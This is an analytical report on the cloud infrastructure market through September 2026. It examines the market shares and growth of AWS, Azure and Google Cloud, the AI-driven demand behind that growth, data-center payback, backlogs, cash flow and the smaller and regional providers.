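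Google Cloud grew faster than the market, while AWS and Azure grew more slowly, even though AWS had its best quarter in nearly five years. Since the three clouds' combined growth rate is so close to the market's, the smaller clouds must have grown at roughly that rate too. This comparison is only approximate because Google Cloud's reported revenue includes office software that Synergy leaves out.

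Carpinelli and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the three clouds' revenue was growing at rates "well above 20%". That description fits the total better than it fits AWS, which grew by 20% in the September 2025 quarter. They also counted Microsoft Cloud revenue instead of Azure's, which lowers the combined rate.

| Growth of the three-cloud total | With Azure | With Microsoft Cloud |
|---|---|---|
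| September 2025 quarter, over a year earlier | 28% | 25% |
| September 2026 quarter, over a year earlier | 56% | 45% |
| Four quarters to September 2026, over the previous four | about 45% | about 37% |

(The four-quarter rates use the reported quarterly revenues, which put the earlier year's total with Azure at $254 billion. That is slightly above the $250 billion derived from Carpinelli and colleagues' rounded total.)

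Revenue grew about 55% in the latest quarter if Microsoft's part is Azure, and about 45% if it is Microsoft Cloud, so "well above 20%" is now an understatement on either definition. The four-quarter rates better show how much revenue grew over a whole year, and they are less sensitive to a single quarter of hardware sales. The lowest of them, 37%, is nearly twice 20%, and AWS's latest growth is also nearly twice 20%.

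## What is driving the growth, and do new data centers pay for themselves?

AI probably accounts for more than half of the recent growth in cloud revenue, and it also increases sales of ordinary computing and storage. A new AI data center would earn back its cost in less than a year at list prices, but two to three years is more realistic given discounts and idle time. Even that depends on a few large customers continuing to pay.

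### How much of the growth is AI?

*Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that AWS's AI business passed a run rate of $25 billion in the June 2026 quarter, when AWS as a whole had a run rate of $169 billion. AI therefore made up about 15% of AWS's revenue.

AI's share of AWS's growth was larger, because AI revenue had more than doubled in a year. A $25 billion run rate is about $6.3 billion a quarter, so AI brought in at most $3.1 billion in the same quarter of 2025. AI revenue therefore grew by $3.1 billion to $6.3 billion, or 28 to 55% of AWS's $11.3 billion increase. On the same assumptions, the rest of AWS grew by 16 to 29%.

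The best recent evidence of what is driving Azure's growth comes from dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), which the outlet labels as AI-assisted. It reports that OpenAI alone paid Microsoft $10 billion in the September 2026 quarter. If all of that went to Azure, it would be 30% of Azure's revenue. Some of the money may have paid for other things, but Azure also has many other AI customers. Google Cloud's Thomas Kurian credited the latest quarter's growth to both AI and core cloud services, but didn't say how much each contributed.

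Estimates for the whole market vary greatly. Monitor's *Prihodki oblačnih storitev dosegli rekordnih 168 milijard dolarjev* (2026), an article in a Slovenian technology magazine, puts AI services at about a third of market revenue and presents this alongside Synergy's figures. Two other accounts of the same Synergy data, ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026) and Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026), give the market's size, growth and company shares but no AI share, so the one-third figure comes only from Monitor.

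It is plausible, though. CoreWeave, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the AI company xAI) together hold about 8% of the market, and nearly all of that is AI. AWS's AI business adds about 4%. AI would then have to make up about a third of everyone else's revenue, including Azure's and Google Cloud's, which fits what OpenAI pays Microsoft.

Gartner, another research firm, has a far lower estimate, expecting spending on "AI-optimised" infrastructure to rise 96% to $42.3 billion in all of 2026 (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *Global AI-optimised IaaS spending to rise 96% in 2026 to $42 billion*). A third of Synergy's market would be $56 billion in a single quarter. Gartner counts only raw rented computing, not AI models or development platforms. Even so, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft alone would reach $40 billion a year at their latest rate, so Gartner's category must exclude much of what people usually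 mean by AI cloud revenue.

If Monitor's third is right, we can roughly estimate how much AI contributed to market growth. Revenue from generative AI cloud services was growing by 140 to 180% a year in mid-2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Nears $100 Billion Milestone*. A quarter later, revenue from rented GPUs was growing by over 200% (Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase*). If AI revenue grew by 140 to 200% over the following year, to $56 billion a quarter, it would have contributed $33 billion to $37 billion (55 to 62%) of the market's $60 billion increase. All other cloud revenue would have grown by 25 to 32%, well above the whole market's 17% in late 2023.

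### AI also needs ordinary computers

Some of that other growth comes from AI too. As in Kurian's example, a customer who runs an AI agent also pays for ordinary computing, storage and a database.

Training can also add to demand for ordinary cloud services. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. If the task is writing software, each attempt may need its own virtual server to run the code and check the result. According to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), Amazon's Andy Jassy named this kind of training and agents' use of tools as sources of demand for AWS's ordinary services. He also said that customers prefer to run AI models close to their data, which gives them a reason to move more data into AWS.

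Two pieces of evidence support Jassy's account, though he has a stake in it. He said AWS's revenue from core computing and storage was growing at its fastest rate in several years (ServerNews). Anthropic has also agreed to rent $11.6 billion of capacity from Akamai, a smaller cloud company, for work that runs on CPUs rather than AI chips (DCD's *Akamai signs $11.6bn compute deal with Anthropic*).

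It is still unclear how much ordinary cloud revenue depends on AI. Companies were moving work from their own servers to the cloud long before ChatGPT, and Jassy estimates that 85% of global IT spending is still on-premises. A bank that moves its payroll system to AWS in 2026 adds to the same revenue line as an AI lab that rents CPUs to test code.

### A few buyers and a very large backlog

The three companies reported a combined backlog of $1.8 trillion at the end of September 2026. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) compares the totals, which differ in scope.

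| | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog ($ billion) | about 578 | 677 | 561 |
| Contracts included | AWS | All of Microsoft's commercial business, including office software | Google Cloud |
| When it falls due | 6.1 years left on average | 2.3 years on average | Just over 55% within two years |

AWS's backlog equals about three years of revenue at its latest run rate, and Google Cloud's equals more than four and a half years. AWS's backlog rose by $82 billion in one quarter, from $496 billion in June.

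Much of this comes from very few customers. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the company's commercial backlog, then $625 billion. OpenAI's share is about $280 billion, or seven years of spending at its latest rate of $10 billion a quarter. The AWS and Google Cloud totals combine all customers, so they don't show how much OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to spend. Each lab has made a multi-year commitment to use several gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium AI chips.

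Backlog is money that customers have promised to pay, so its value depends on whether they can. A large bank can pay its cloud bill from existing profits, but an AI lab that has committed to spend more than it currently earns needs fast sales growth or new investors.

The cloud companies are among those investors. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and both Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, as Carpinelli and colleagues noted. If a cloud company invests $5 billion in a lab and the lab spends it on that company's servers, cloud revenue rises by $5 billion even though no outside money has come in. The lab still gets its computing, but the sale is weaker evidence of demand than a sale to an unrelated customer.

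These stakes also affect the parents' profits. Amazon recorded a $9.5 billion pre-tax gain on its Anthropic investments in the September 2025 quarter, equal to more than half of its $17.4 billion operating income, according to Amazon (2026). The gain isn't counted in operating income, so it doesn't inflate AWS's reported margin.

Alphabet's latest quarterly filing also lists $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar support for other companies' data centers and power equipment (Rijo). If a tenant of one of those data centers fails to pay, Alphabet may have to. If that tenant is also a Google Cloud customer in which Alphabet owns shares, Alphabet would lose revenue and investment value at the same time.

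### Shortages limit what the clouds can sell

Demand exceeds supply at all three clouds. Jassy said in July that AWS would be unable to meet all its demand in 2026 and probably in 2027. In October, Microsoft said some capacity it had ordered from outside companies had arrived late, and Google Cloud also said its supply was constrained, according to Sean. AWS was installing about 570,000 AI chips a quarter, and Jassy said customers were taking them almost as fast as AWS could install them.

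When a cloud company has already rented out all its AI machines, its AI revenue can grow only if it adds machines or raises prices. Suppose it has 1,000 racks and orders for 1,500. It gets paid for 1,000, and if the building for the other 500 opens three months late, the revenue from them starts three months late too. During a shortage, growth rates therefore depend more on which companies obtained chips, buildings and electricity than on whose services customers prefer.

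Shortages also keep prices high. AWS was able to raise its reservation prices by about 20% in July partly because customers had few alternatives. If supply catches up, the clouds will sell more computing, but possibly at lower prices, so revenue growth could slow even if use keeps growing quickly. Supply may take a while to catch up. Monitor reports that power shortages are lengthening construction schedules and that some local authorities have stopped new data centers under public pressure.

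Cloud companies can fill part of the gap by renting from specialist AI clouds, but they then share the profit. Jassy estimated that renting this way lowers operating margin by about 35 percentage points compared with leasing a data center long term. That would reduce AWS's margin of 39% to about 4%. His estimate may be high, because he was criticizing a practice that he says AWS mostly avoids.

### How long does one rack take to pay for itself?

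Carpinelli and colleagues calculated the payback time for the 72-GPU Nvidia rack, which costs $4.5 million including its share of the building. In October 2025, renting one for a year at list price cost $6.6 million at CoreWeave, $6.7 million at AWS and $10.1 million at Oracle. Electricity, maintenance and other running costs come to about $190,000 a year.

The payback time in years is

T = C / (p × u × R − O)

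where *C* is the installed cost, *R* is a year's rent at list price and *O* is the yearly running cost. The other two terms are *p*, the fraction of list price that customers pay, and *u*, the fraction of the year for which they pay.

With AWS's prices and no discounts or idle time, T is 4.5 / (6.68 − 0.19), or 0.7 years. With Oracle's prices, it is less than half a year. Carpinelli and colleagues settled on "around 1 year" because they left out several things that are hard to measure, including discounts, idle time, broken chips and the cost of the software that runs the cloud. They also left out extra revenue from storage and networking, which would shorten the payback.

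Prices in long contracts are mostly private, so *p* has to be an assumption. The October 2026 index of actual H100 rental prices at specialist AI clouds was 53% of AWS's list price for the same chip. Those clouds are not AWS, but their prices suggest that half of AWS's list price is a reasonable case to test.

| Price paid, as a share of AWS's list price | Share of the year rented | Yearly revenue ($ million) | Payback (years) |
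|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| 75% | 90% | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 80% | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 60% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 80% | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Staff, software and sales costs lengthen the payback period further. If they take 20% of revenue, the payback period in the middle row rises from 1.8 years to 2.3. If a finished rack waits six months for electricity, that adds another half-year.

A customer that signs a long contract gets a lower price but usually has to pay whether or not it uses the machine, so idle time is less of a risk for the cloud company. A five-year contract at half price can be safer for the company than hourly rental at full price, as long as the customer stays solvent.

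Jassy's figures are much less optimistic than the list-price calculation. He told investors that servers and networking equipment break even in less than three years and that customers usually commit to AI capacity for at least five (Millward). A $3.0 million rack, excluding its share of the building, could break even in three years on 18% of AWS's list-price revenue if the $0.19 million were the only other cost. So he could be right even if the one-year estimate is far too short.

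### Do the companies' totals agree?

If new data centers pay for themselves, one year's capital expenditure should lead to a large increase in the companies' revenue by the following year.

Amazon's capital expenditure was $115.9 billion in the four quarters to September 2025, calculated as operating cash flow minus free cash flow (the cash left after that expenditure). Carpinelli and colleagues cited plans by Microsoft to spend about $80 billion in the year to June 2025 and by Alphabet to spend $75 billion in calendar 2025. The three figures total about $270 billion, but Microsoft's and Alphabet's were early plans, and actual spending was probably somewhat higher.

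Over the next year, the three clouds' quarterly revenue rose by $39.3 billion, or $157 billion annualized. The companies had therefore spent about $1.70 for every dollar of yearly revenue they added. A rack rented at half of AWS's list price for 80% of the year costs almost the same per dollar of yearly revenue. At full list price, it would cost about $0.67.

The match is partly luck, because the totals include much besides AI racks:

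- **Unfinished sites and internal use.** Some of the $270 billion went into buildings that hadn't opened, warehouses, or servers for products such as Google Search. If a quarter went to unfinished sites and a quarter of the rest to the parents' own uses, about $150 billion would remain, or a little under $1 per dollar of revenue.
- **Earlier and outside capacity.** Some of the new revenue came from sites that the companies had paid for before this period, or from machines they rent from others. Counting those costs would raise the ratio.
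- **Hardware sales.** The run rate counts the quarter's TPU system sales four times. If they came to $5 billion, the added yearly revenue would be only $137 billion without them, and the ratio would be almost $2.

Revenue also has to cover running costs, so profit is a stricter test. AWS's and Google Cloud's combined operating income rose from $15.0 billion to $28.9 billion a quarter, according to Haranas. That is about $56 billion more a year, or 49% of the revenue they added. Amazon and Alphabet had spent about $191 billion the year before, or 3.4 years of the extra profit. This probably overstates the payback time, because it counts all of both parent companies' spending and because depreciation has already been subtracted from operating income. Based on this and the rack calculation, two to three years is a reasonable estimate for capacity that the clouds rent out.

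For 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Alphabet $195 billion to $205 billion, roughly $590 billion in total. To match the earlier ratio of added revenue to spending, the three would have to add about $340 billion of yearly revenue, more than twice the latest increase. Part of the extra spending covers higher prices for the same equipment. Amazon raised its plan by $20 billion in July because memory and other components had become more expensive.

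### Cash flow and depreciation

Alphabet's spending now exceeds the cash its business generates. Its free cash flow was minus $5.9 billion in the June 2026 quarter, the first negative figure in its 22 years as a public company, and minus $9.1 billion in the September quarter, according to ServerNews' *Alphabet не оправдала ожиданий инвесторов по выручке и прибыли* (2026). Its long-term debt rose from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion in a year. Its shares fell 12% after the results. Alphabet expects its capital expenditure to rise again in 2027, to more than $300 billion.

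Amazon is in a similar position. Its free cash flow over the four quarters to September 2026 was minus $42.4 billion, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier, even though its operating cash flow rose 29%.

A company can have negative cash flow even if its data centers are profitable. Suppose it invests $100 million in the first year, $200 million in the second and $400 million in the third, and every project returns half its cost each year, starting the year after it is built. Each project pays for itself in two years, but in the third year the company receives $150 million and spends $400 million. It would have plenty of cash if it stopped expanding. Until then, it has to borrow or use profits from other businesses.

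Depreciation is a more serious problem because it continues after expansion stops. Companies spread a machine's cost over the years they expect to use it. A $3.0 million rack costs $0.5 million a year if it lasts six years and $1.0 million if it lasts three. The rack that earns $2.7 million a year has an operating margin of about 50% with a six-year life and about 30% with a three-year life, after running costs, the 20% overhead and $0.1 million a year for the building. If a company expects six years and gets three, it will have overstated its early profits.

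Carpinelli and colleagues thought critics might be overstating this risk, because a machine that pays for itself quickly can be profitable even if its life is short, and older chips can be moved to less demanding work. Recent prices support the second point. AWS's list price for the H100, a 2022 chip, was about a third higher in July 2026 than in March 2025. But this happened during a shortage, and a large supply of newer chips could quickly lower the price of older ones.

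They were more worried about long-run cash flow. A company that replaces its servers every few years must keep spending heavily just to maintain its capacity, so even a profitable AI data center may leave less cash for shareholders than older kinds of investment that last longer.

### Can AWS keep growing by more than 40%?

Jassy forecasts that AWS's revenue will grow by over 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and that it could reach $1 trillion a year within five to ten years. From its current run rate of $184 billion, reaching $1 trillion would take growth of about 40% a year over five years, or about 18% a year over ten.

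Good evidence supports the nearer part of this forecast. AWS has a large backlog and has been short of capacity, and Jassy says it has planned its capital expenditure for the next eight to ten quarters. Past forecasts have also been too low. In mid-2025, Synergy Research Group expected the market to grow by an average of more than 20% a year over the next five years, and a year later it was growing by 55%.

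But returns could fall even if growth meets the forecast. Amazon spent $2.20 in the year to September 2025 for each dollar of yearly revenue that AWS went on to add. It spent $210.7 billion in the following year, and 40% growth from AWS's current size would add $74 billion, so the cost would rise to about $2.90 per added dollar. Keeping it at $2.20 would require growth of about 51%. Amazon's spending includes robots and satellites as well as data centers, and some of the new sites will open later, so the increase is only a warning sign.

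AWS's later growth may also come partly from selling hardware. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that Amazon intends to offer its Trainium chips outside AWS by the end of 2027. If Amazon counts those sales as AWS revenue, AWS's growth in 2028 will be harder to interpret, as Google Cloud's is now.

Alphabet expects to record just over 55% of Google Cloud's $561 billion backlog, or about $308 billion, as revenue within two years. That averages $38.6 billion a quarter, 26% above the latest quarter, before counting new contracts or pay-as-you-go customers. This average is a rough lower limit on quarterly revenue over that period only if customers pay and Google can deliver the capacity on time.

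Sceptics doubt that the customers can pay. Synergy's John Dinsdale expects profitability to be "a huge challenge" for many of the newer companies in the cloud market, a group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave, and he expects some to merge (Haranas). If an AI lab cut its orders, the cloud company would still have its buildings, debt and commitments to suppliers. Alphabet alone has $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, for electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers, and another $130.5 billion of data-center and energy leases that haven't started.

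Carpinelli and colleagues also saw a risk in building too little, because a cloud company that does so loses customers to competitors, and demand has been growing too fast to predict. They expected a slump to hurt independent AI labs most, since Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet have other profitable businesses. These three companies are therefore likely to survive a mistake, but their cloud revenue could still fall well short of the forecasts, because the labs are among their largest customers.

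## What share of the public-cloud market do the three hold, and who has the rest?

The three largest clouds held 61% of the market for cloud infrastructure services in the quarter to September 2026, according to Synergy Research Group. More than a hundred smaller companies share the remaining 39%, about $66 billion, and as a group they are growing faster than the top three. Other published figures for the top three's share range from 65% to 71%, mostly because research firms count different services.

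### Three years at 61 to 63%

Synergy's count covers rented computing and storage, development platforms, and hosted private clouds, which a provider runs for a single customer. Synergy tracks more than 120 providers, according to *Cloud Infrastructure Services*, a description of the research by its parent company, TechInsights.

The 2023 and 2024 shares below come from Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). The March 2026 figures come from CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* and ServerNews' *Рынок облачных услуг во II квартале показал самый высокий темп роста* (2026). The figures for the latest quarter come from Haranas and ServerNews.

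| Quarter to | Market ($ billion) | AWS | Microsoft | Google | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 68 | | | | 61% |
| September 2024 | about 84 | | | | 62% |
| September 2025 | 106.9 | 29% | 20% | 13% | 63% |
| December 2025 | 119.1 | 28% | 21% | 14% | 63% |
| March 2026 | 128.6 | 28% | 21% | 14% | 63% |
| June 2026 | 143.4 | 28% | 20% | 15% | 63% |
| September 2026 | 168 | 26% | 19% | 16% | 61% |

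(The September 2025 shares add up to 62% because of rounding.)

The three providers' combined share has barely moved while the market has grown to two and a half times its 2023 size. The split among the three has changed much more. AWS had a little over 32% in 2021 and now has 26%, while Google gained three points in the last year. Google, the smallest of the three, is still about four times as large as Oracle, which is in fourth place.

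### Why some articles say 67 or 68%

The three largest clouds held 67% of the public-cloud market in the June 2026 quarter, according to Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026). They held 63% of the whole market (28%, 20% and 15%), which adds only hosted private cloud, where their share is smaller.

The two figures are easy to confuse. CRN reported that the three received 67% of spending on cloud infrastructure services, but the company shares it listed add up to 63%.

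The two shares also give a rough size for hosted private cloud. The three clouds' 63% of $143.4 billion is $90.3 billion. If all of that was public-cloud revenue and made up 67% of the public-cloud market, then public cloud came to about $135 billion. That leaves nearly $9 billion, or 6% of the whole market, for hosted private cloud. Synergy's growth rates fit this estimate. Public cloud grew by 47% and the whole market by 43%, as one would expect if hosted private cloud hadn't grown.

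If hosted private cloud was still around $9 billion in the September 2026 quarter, the three held about 64% of the public-cloud market, down from 67% in the June quarter.

### What Omdia, Gartner and IDC count

Omdia estimated that the three held 65% of a $95.3 billion market in the June 2025 quarter, the same share that Carpinelli and colleagues used (Cyprus Mail, *AI demand drives surge in cloud spending to 95.3 billion*, 2025). Omdia's estimate rose to 66% of $102.6 billion in the next quarter (Advanced Television, *Global cloud infrastructure spend up 25% in Q3*, 2025).

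| Research firm | What it counts | Period | Market ($ billion) | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy | Rented computing, platforms, hosted private cloud | September 2026 quarter | 168 | 61% |
| Synergy, public cloud only | Rented computing, platforms | June 2026 quarter | about 135 | 67% |
| Omdia | Rented computing, platforms | December 2025 quarter | 110.9 | 66% |
| Gartner | Raw computing only | 2024 | 171.8 | 71% |
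| IDC | Rented computing, platforms, finished software | 2026 (forecast) | over 1,000 | probably under half |

**Omdia**'s *Global Cloud Infrastructure Spending Rose 29% in Q4 2025* counts computing and platforms that outside providers host and offer over the internet, which is close to what Synergy counts as public cloud. For the December 2025 quarter, Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* gives the three 63% of the whole market and 68% of public cloud. By the same calculation as before, public cloud came to about $110 billion, close to Omdia's $110.9 billion.

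Omdia and Synergy disagree more about Google. Omdia gives it 12% of the market, which works out to $13.3 billion, while Synergy gives it 14% of a market it estimates to be larger, which works out to $16.7 billion. Google Cloud's reported revenue of $17.7 billion that quarter includes Workspace, so each firm has to estimate how much to exclude.

**Gartner** gives the three the highest combined share because it counts only raw computing. In 2024 Amazon had 37.7% of that market, Microsoft 23.9% and Google 9.0% (Gartner, 2025). Their combined share rose from 70.1% in 2023 to 70.7%. This narrow count favors AWS, because Gartner's $64.8 billion for Amazon is 60% of AWS's 2024 revenue, while its $15.5 billion for Google is only 36% of Google Cloud's. The rest of Google Cloud's revenue came from products such as databases, AI platforms and Workspace.

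**IDC** includes finished software, so its market is far larger. In *Global Public Cloud Spending to Surpass $1 Trillion in 2026*, Minonne (2026) attributes more than half of the spending to such software. The closest matching revenue for the three clouds is the total with Microsoft Cloud, about $485 billion over the four quarters to September 2026. That would be a little under half of $1 trillion, but the comparison is rough because the periods differ and the forecast dates from March.

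Omdia and Gartner both forecast much slower growth for 2026 than Synergy has measured. Omdia forecast 27% for the year. In August, Gartner (2026) still forecast 29% for raw computing, although Synergy had already measured 43% for its wider market.

### Checking the shares against reported revenue

Synergy's shares for the latest quarter imply less revenue for AWS, Azure and Google Cloud than the companies reported. AWS's 26% share comes to about $43.7 billion, while Amazon reported $45.98 billion, according to 장 (2026), in *[AI 고속도로] AI에 클라우드 판 '흔들'…구글·MS 맹추격에 아마존 1위 수성 '비상'*.

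The table shows reported revenue minus Synergy's implied revenue. Since Synergy rounds shares to whole percentage points, each figure could be off by $0.5 billion to $0.8 billion.

| Quarter to | AWS gap ($ billion) | Azure gap ($ billion) | Google Cloud gap ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| December 2025 | 2.3 | −0.9 | 1.0 |
| June 2026 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| September 2026 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 |

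AWS's gap has stayed at around $2 billion. It could come from finished software, such as AWS's call-center programs, but Amazon doesn't publish its revenue from that software.

Synergy's estimate of Microsoft's share fell from 21% in March to 19% in September. Dividing Azure's reported revenue by Synergy's figure for the whole market gives a smaller drop, from 20.2% to 19.7%. Synergy's estimate was therefore too high in March and too low in September relative to reported revenue, which a fixed difference in definitions can't explain. The likelier reason is that Microsoft didn't publish Azure's quarterly revenue until September 2026, so Synergy had to estimate it. Part of the 2-point fall may be a correction to Synergy's earlier estimates.

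Google Cloud's gap roughly tripled between December 2025 and June 2026. Workspace is an established product and is unlikely to have grown that quickly, but the June quarter was the first to include TPU system sales. If Synergy excludes those sales as hardware, that would explain most of the change. Wiz may explain some of the rest.

The change in Google Cloud's gap gives a rough idea of how large TPU system sales might be, though Synergy hasn't confirmed how it treats these sales. The gap widened by about $2.5 billion in the year to September 2026, or by between $1 billion and $4 billion allowing for rounding. If Synergy excludes the sales entirely, they were probably no more than $4 billion that quarter.

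The gap could widen further. Google expects TPU system sales to rise in the December quarter and by much more in 2027, according to 장, which would make its reported revenue a worse guide to its share of rented computing.

Dividing the three clouds' reported revenue by Synergy's market total also gives a misleading share. The reported $109.9 billion is 65% of Synergy's $168 billion, but it includes office software and machines that Synergy's total probably leaves out.

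### How to grow by half and still lose share

A company loses share whenever it grows more slowly than the market:

new share = old share × (1 + company growth) / (1 + market growth)

AWS had 29% of the market in September 2025. Over the next year, its revenue grew by 39% while the market grew by 55%, so its share fell to 26% (29% × 1.39 / 1.55). To keep its old share, AWS would have needed about $5 billion more revenue in the latest quarter. Its quarterly revenue still rose by $13 billion over the year, about as much as Oracle and Alibaba together earned in this market in the latest quarter.

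The same happened to the three combined. Synergy now estimates the year-earlier market at $108 billion, according to ServerNews, slightly more than it first did.

| | September 2025 quarter ($ billion) | September 2026 quarter ($ billion) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three largest clouds | 68 | 102 | 51% |
| Everyone else | 40 | 66 | 64% |
| Whole market | 108 | 168 | 55% |

The three companies' combined reported revenue grew by 56%, which suggested that the smaller clouds were growing at about the same rate. On Synergy's count, the smaller clouds grew faster, by between 60% and 68% allowing for rounding. Most of the difference comes from Google Cloud, whose reported revenue grew faster than the part of it that Synergy appears to count.

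AWS's overall share could also fall without its share of any one kind of service falling. Suppose a market consists of $80 of ordinary services and $20 of AI services, and a company has 32% of the first and 20% of the second. It starts with $29.60, or just under 30% of the market. If ordinary services then grow by 25% and AI services by 165%, the market reaches $153. The company still has 32% of ordinary services and 20% of AI services, and its revenue has grown by 44%, but its overall share has fallen below 28%.

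The 165% in this example is Synergy's actual growth rate for generative AI cloud services in the year to the June 2026 quarter. AWS's AI business had revenue of about $6.3 billion that quarter. If AI made up a third of the market, as Monitor reported for the following quarter, AWS had roughly 13% of the AI portion, less than half its share of the whole market. CoreWeave, which sells little besides AI computing, grew by 168% in the year to September. It therefore seems to have kept pace with AI services and to have gained share of the whole market because AI became a larger part of it.

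### The other 39%

Synergy's quarterly estimates add up to $559 billion for the four quarters to September 2026, of which the smaller clouds earned about $210 billion. The year before, they earned around $145 billion of $390 billion. Omdia's estimate that the three largest clouds hold 65% of the market implies a similar figure for that earlier year, $135 billion, if only Azure is counted for Microsoft. Counting all of Microsoft Cloud raises it to $190 billion.

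Haranas lists the larger companies in this group. The implied revenue below is each company's share of $168 billion, and rounding could change each figure by about $0.8 billion.

| Company | Share | Implied revenue ($ billion) | Reported cloud revenue and growth | Main products in this market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 4% | 6.7 | $11.6 billion, up 62% | Databases, general computing, large AI clusters |
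| Alibaba | 4% | 6.7 | $7.1 billion, up 45% | General computing and AI, mainly in Asia |
| SpaceX/xAI | 3% | 5.0 | | AI models and computing |
| Anthropic | 2% | 3.4 | | Access to Claude models |
| CoreWeave | 2% | 3.4 | $3.66 billion, up 168% | Rented AI chips |
| Salesforce | 2% | 3.4 | | Platforms for business software |
| Twelve companies with about 1% each | about 12% | about 20 | | Various |
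| All others | about 10% | about 17 | | Various |

Six of the twelve companies with about 1% are Chinese: Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and three state-controlled telephone companies (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom). The other six are OpenAI, IBM, SAP, Akamai and two data-platform companies, Snowflake and Databricks.

The smaller clouds also held 39% in September 2023, but they were a different group. CoreWeave was just starting then, and Synergy Research Group did not yet list SpaceX or Anthropic among the leading clouds. Those three and OpenAI now have about 8% of the market. If the four had almost nothing in 2023, the older small clouds have fallen from nearly 39% to about 31%, while the three largest clouds have returned to their 2023 share. Synergy had already noticed in 2025 that the smallest companies were losing share as a group, even though some were growing quickly.

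**Oracle** sells to companies that already use its databases and to AI labs that need very large clusters. Its share rose from 3% to 4% in a year. The $11.6 billion it reported for its quarter to August is much more than the share Synergy gives it implies, mainly because that figure includes online software for accounting and personnel records.

Alibaba is the largest Chinese cloud. Its reported revenue of $7.1 billion comes only from outside customers and excludes computing for Alibaba's own online stores. This figure is close to Synergy's estimate. Alibaba and the six smaller Chinese clouds together hold roughly 10% of the world market, or about $17 billion a quarter.

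**Specialist AI clouds** probably earned about $23 billion in 2025, according to a Synergy estimate in CIO Dive. That was between 5% and 6% of the year's $419 billion market. CoreWeave, the largest, was earning just over $1.5 billion a quarter at the end of 2025, so most of the $23 billion must have gone to others. By June 2026, nine specialist AI clouds were among the 40 largest clouds.

Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda are the best-known of the rest. Channel Dive describes all three as GPU specialists, like CoreWeave. Crusoe also builds data centers. Synergy's John Dinsdale told Haranas that Nebius is close to the top 20. Neither Nebius nor Crusoe is listed among the companies with about 1% of the market, so each probably had quarterly revenue below about $1 billion in that market. Fluidstack, Together AI and Nscale are smaller and also growing fast, according to ServerNews.

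These companies compete directly with much larger ones for AI customers. CoreWeave, Nebius and Crusoe were all among the 17 companies in Gartner's 2026 comparison of AI infrastructure providers, according to *AWS, Google, Oracle, Microsoft Top Gartner’s Cloud AI Infrastructure List For 2026* (Haranas, 2026), but the leading group was AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

The large clouds sometimes rent computing capacity from other companies. 장 reports that Google Cloud began using outside capacity at the end of the September 2026 quarter because it didn't have enough of its own, and that it planned to use more the next quarter. When Google rents that capacity to its customers, the same computing adds to both Google's revenue and the supplier's.

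**AI labs** are the newest members of the group. Anthropic is included because it sells access to its Claude models, mostly to software developers and other businesses that pay by the token. Its 2% share implies about $3.4 billion a quarter. OpenAI has only about 1%, probably because much of its income comes from ChatGPT subscriptions, which are finished software and should fall outside this market. Anthropic's subscriptions should too, so neither company's share is a good guide to its total revenue.

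SpaceX entered the ranking after acquiring xAI, which develops the Grok models and runs very large AI data centers. Its 3% share implies quarterly revenue of about $5 billion. That could come from selling access to models, renting out machines or both, but Haranas gives no breakdown.

### Shares differ greatly by region

The United States accounted for 44% of the market Synergy measures in the September 2026 quarter, or about $74 billion, according to ServerNews. In the June quarter, the US market grew 49%, compared with 43% worldwide, and Synergy linked the faster growth to the many new data centers in the US. India, Indonesia, Ireland, Canada and Taiwan grew fastest in local currencies in the September quarter. The United Kingdom and Germany are the largest markets in Europe.

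China is the main exception to the three clouds' lead. Customers in mainland China spent $14.7 billion on cloud infrastructure in the December 2025 quarter, up 26%, according to Omdia's *Mainland China Cloud Infrastructure Spending Rises 26% in Q4 2025*. That was 13% of world spending as Omdia measures it, and most of it went to Chinese companies.

Outside mainland China, the three probably held around three-quarters of the market. Omdia puts their worldwide share at 66%, or about $73 billion of $110.9 billion. If none of that came from mainland China, they had 76% of the $96 billion market elsewhere. They do sell a little in China, so their true share elsewhere was slightly lower.

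Estimates for China are uncertain. IDC puts the country's public cloud market at just over 200 billion yuan, or about $28 billion, in the second half of 2025. That figure includes finished software, yet it is about the same as Omdia's narrower count for two quarters.

Alibaba also leads Asia-Pacific as a whole in raw computing, with 22.5% of the market in 2025, up from 20.8%, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Maintains Leading Position by Revenue as Asia Pacific's Largest Cloud Provider* (2026), which cites Gartner's data. Context.ph's *Alibaba Cloud leads Asia Pacific cloud market, report says* reports that it ranked first in mainland China and Hong Kong, second in Malaysia and Indonesia, and third in Singapore. Its share of the world market for raw computing was 7.7%, nearly double Synergy's 4% estimate for its share of the wider cloud market.

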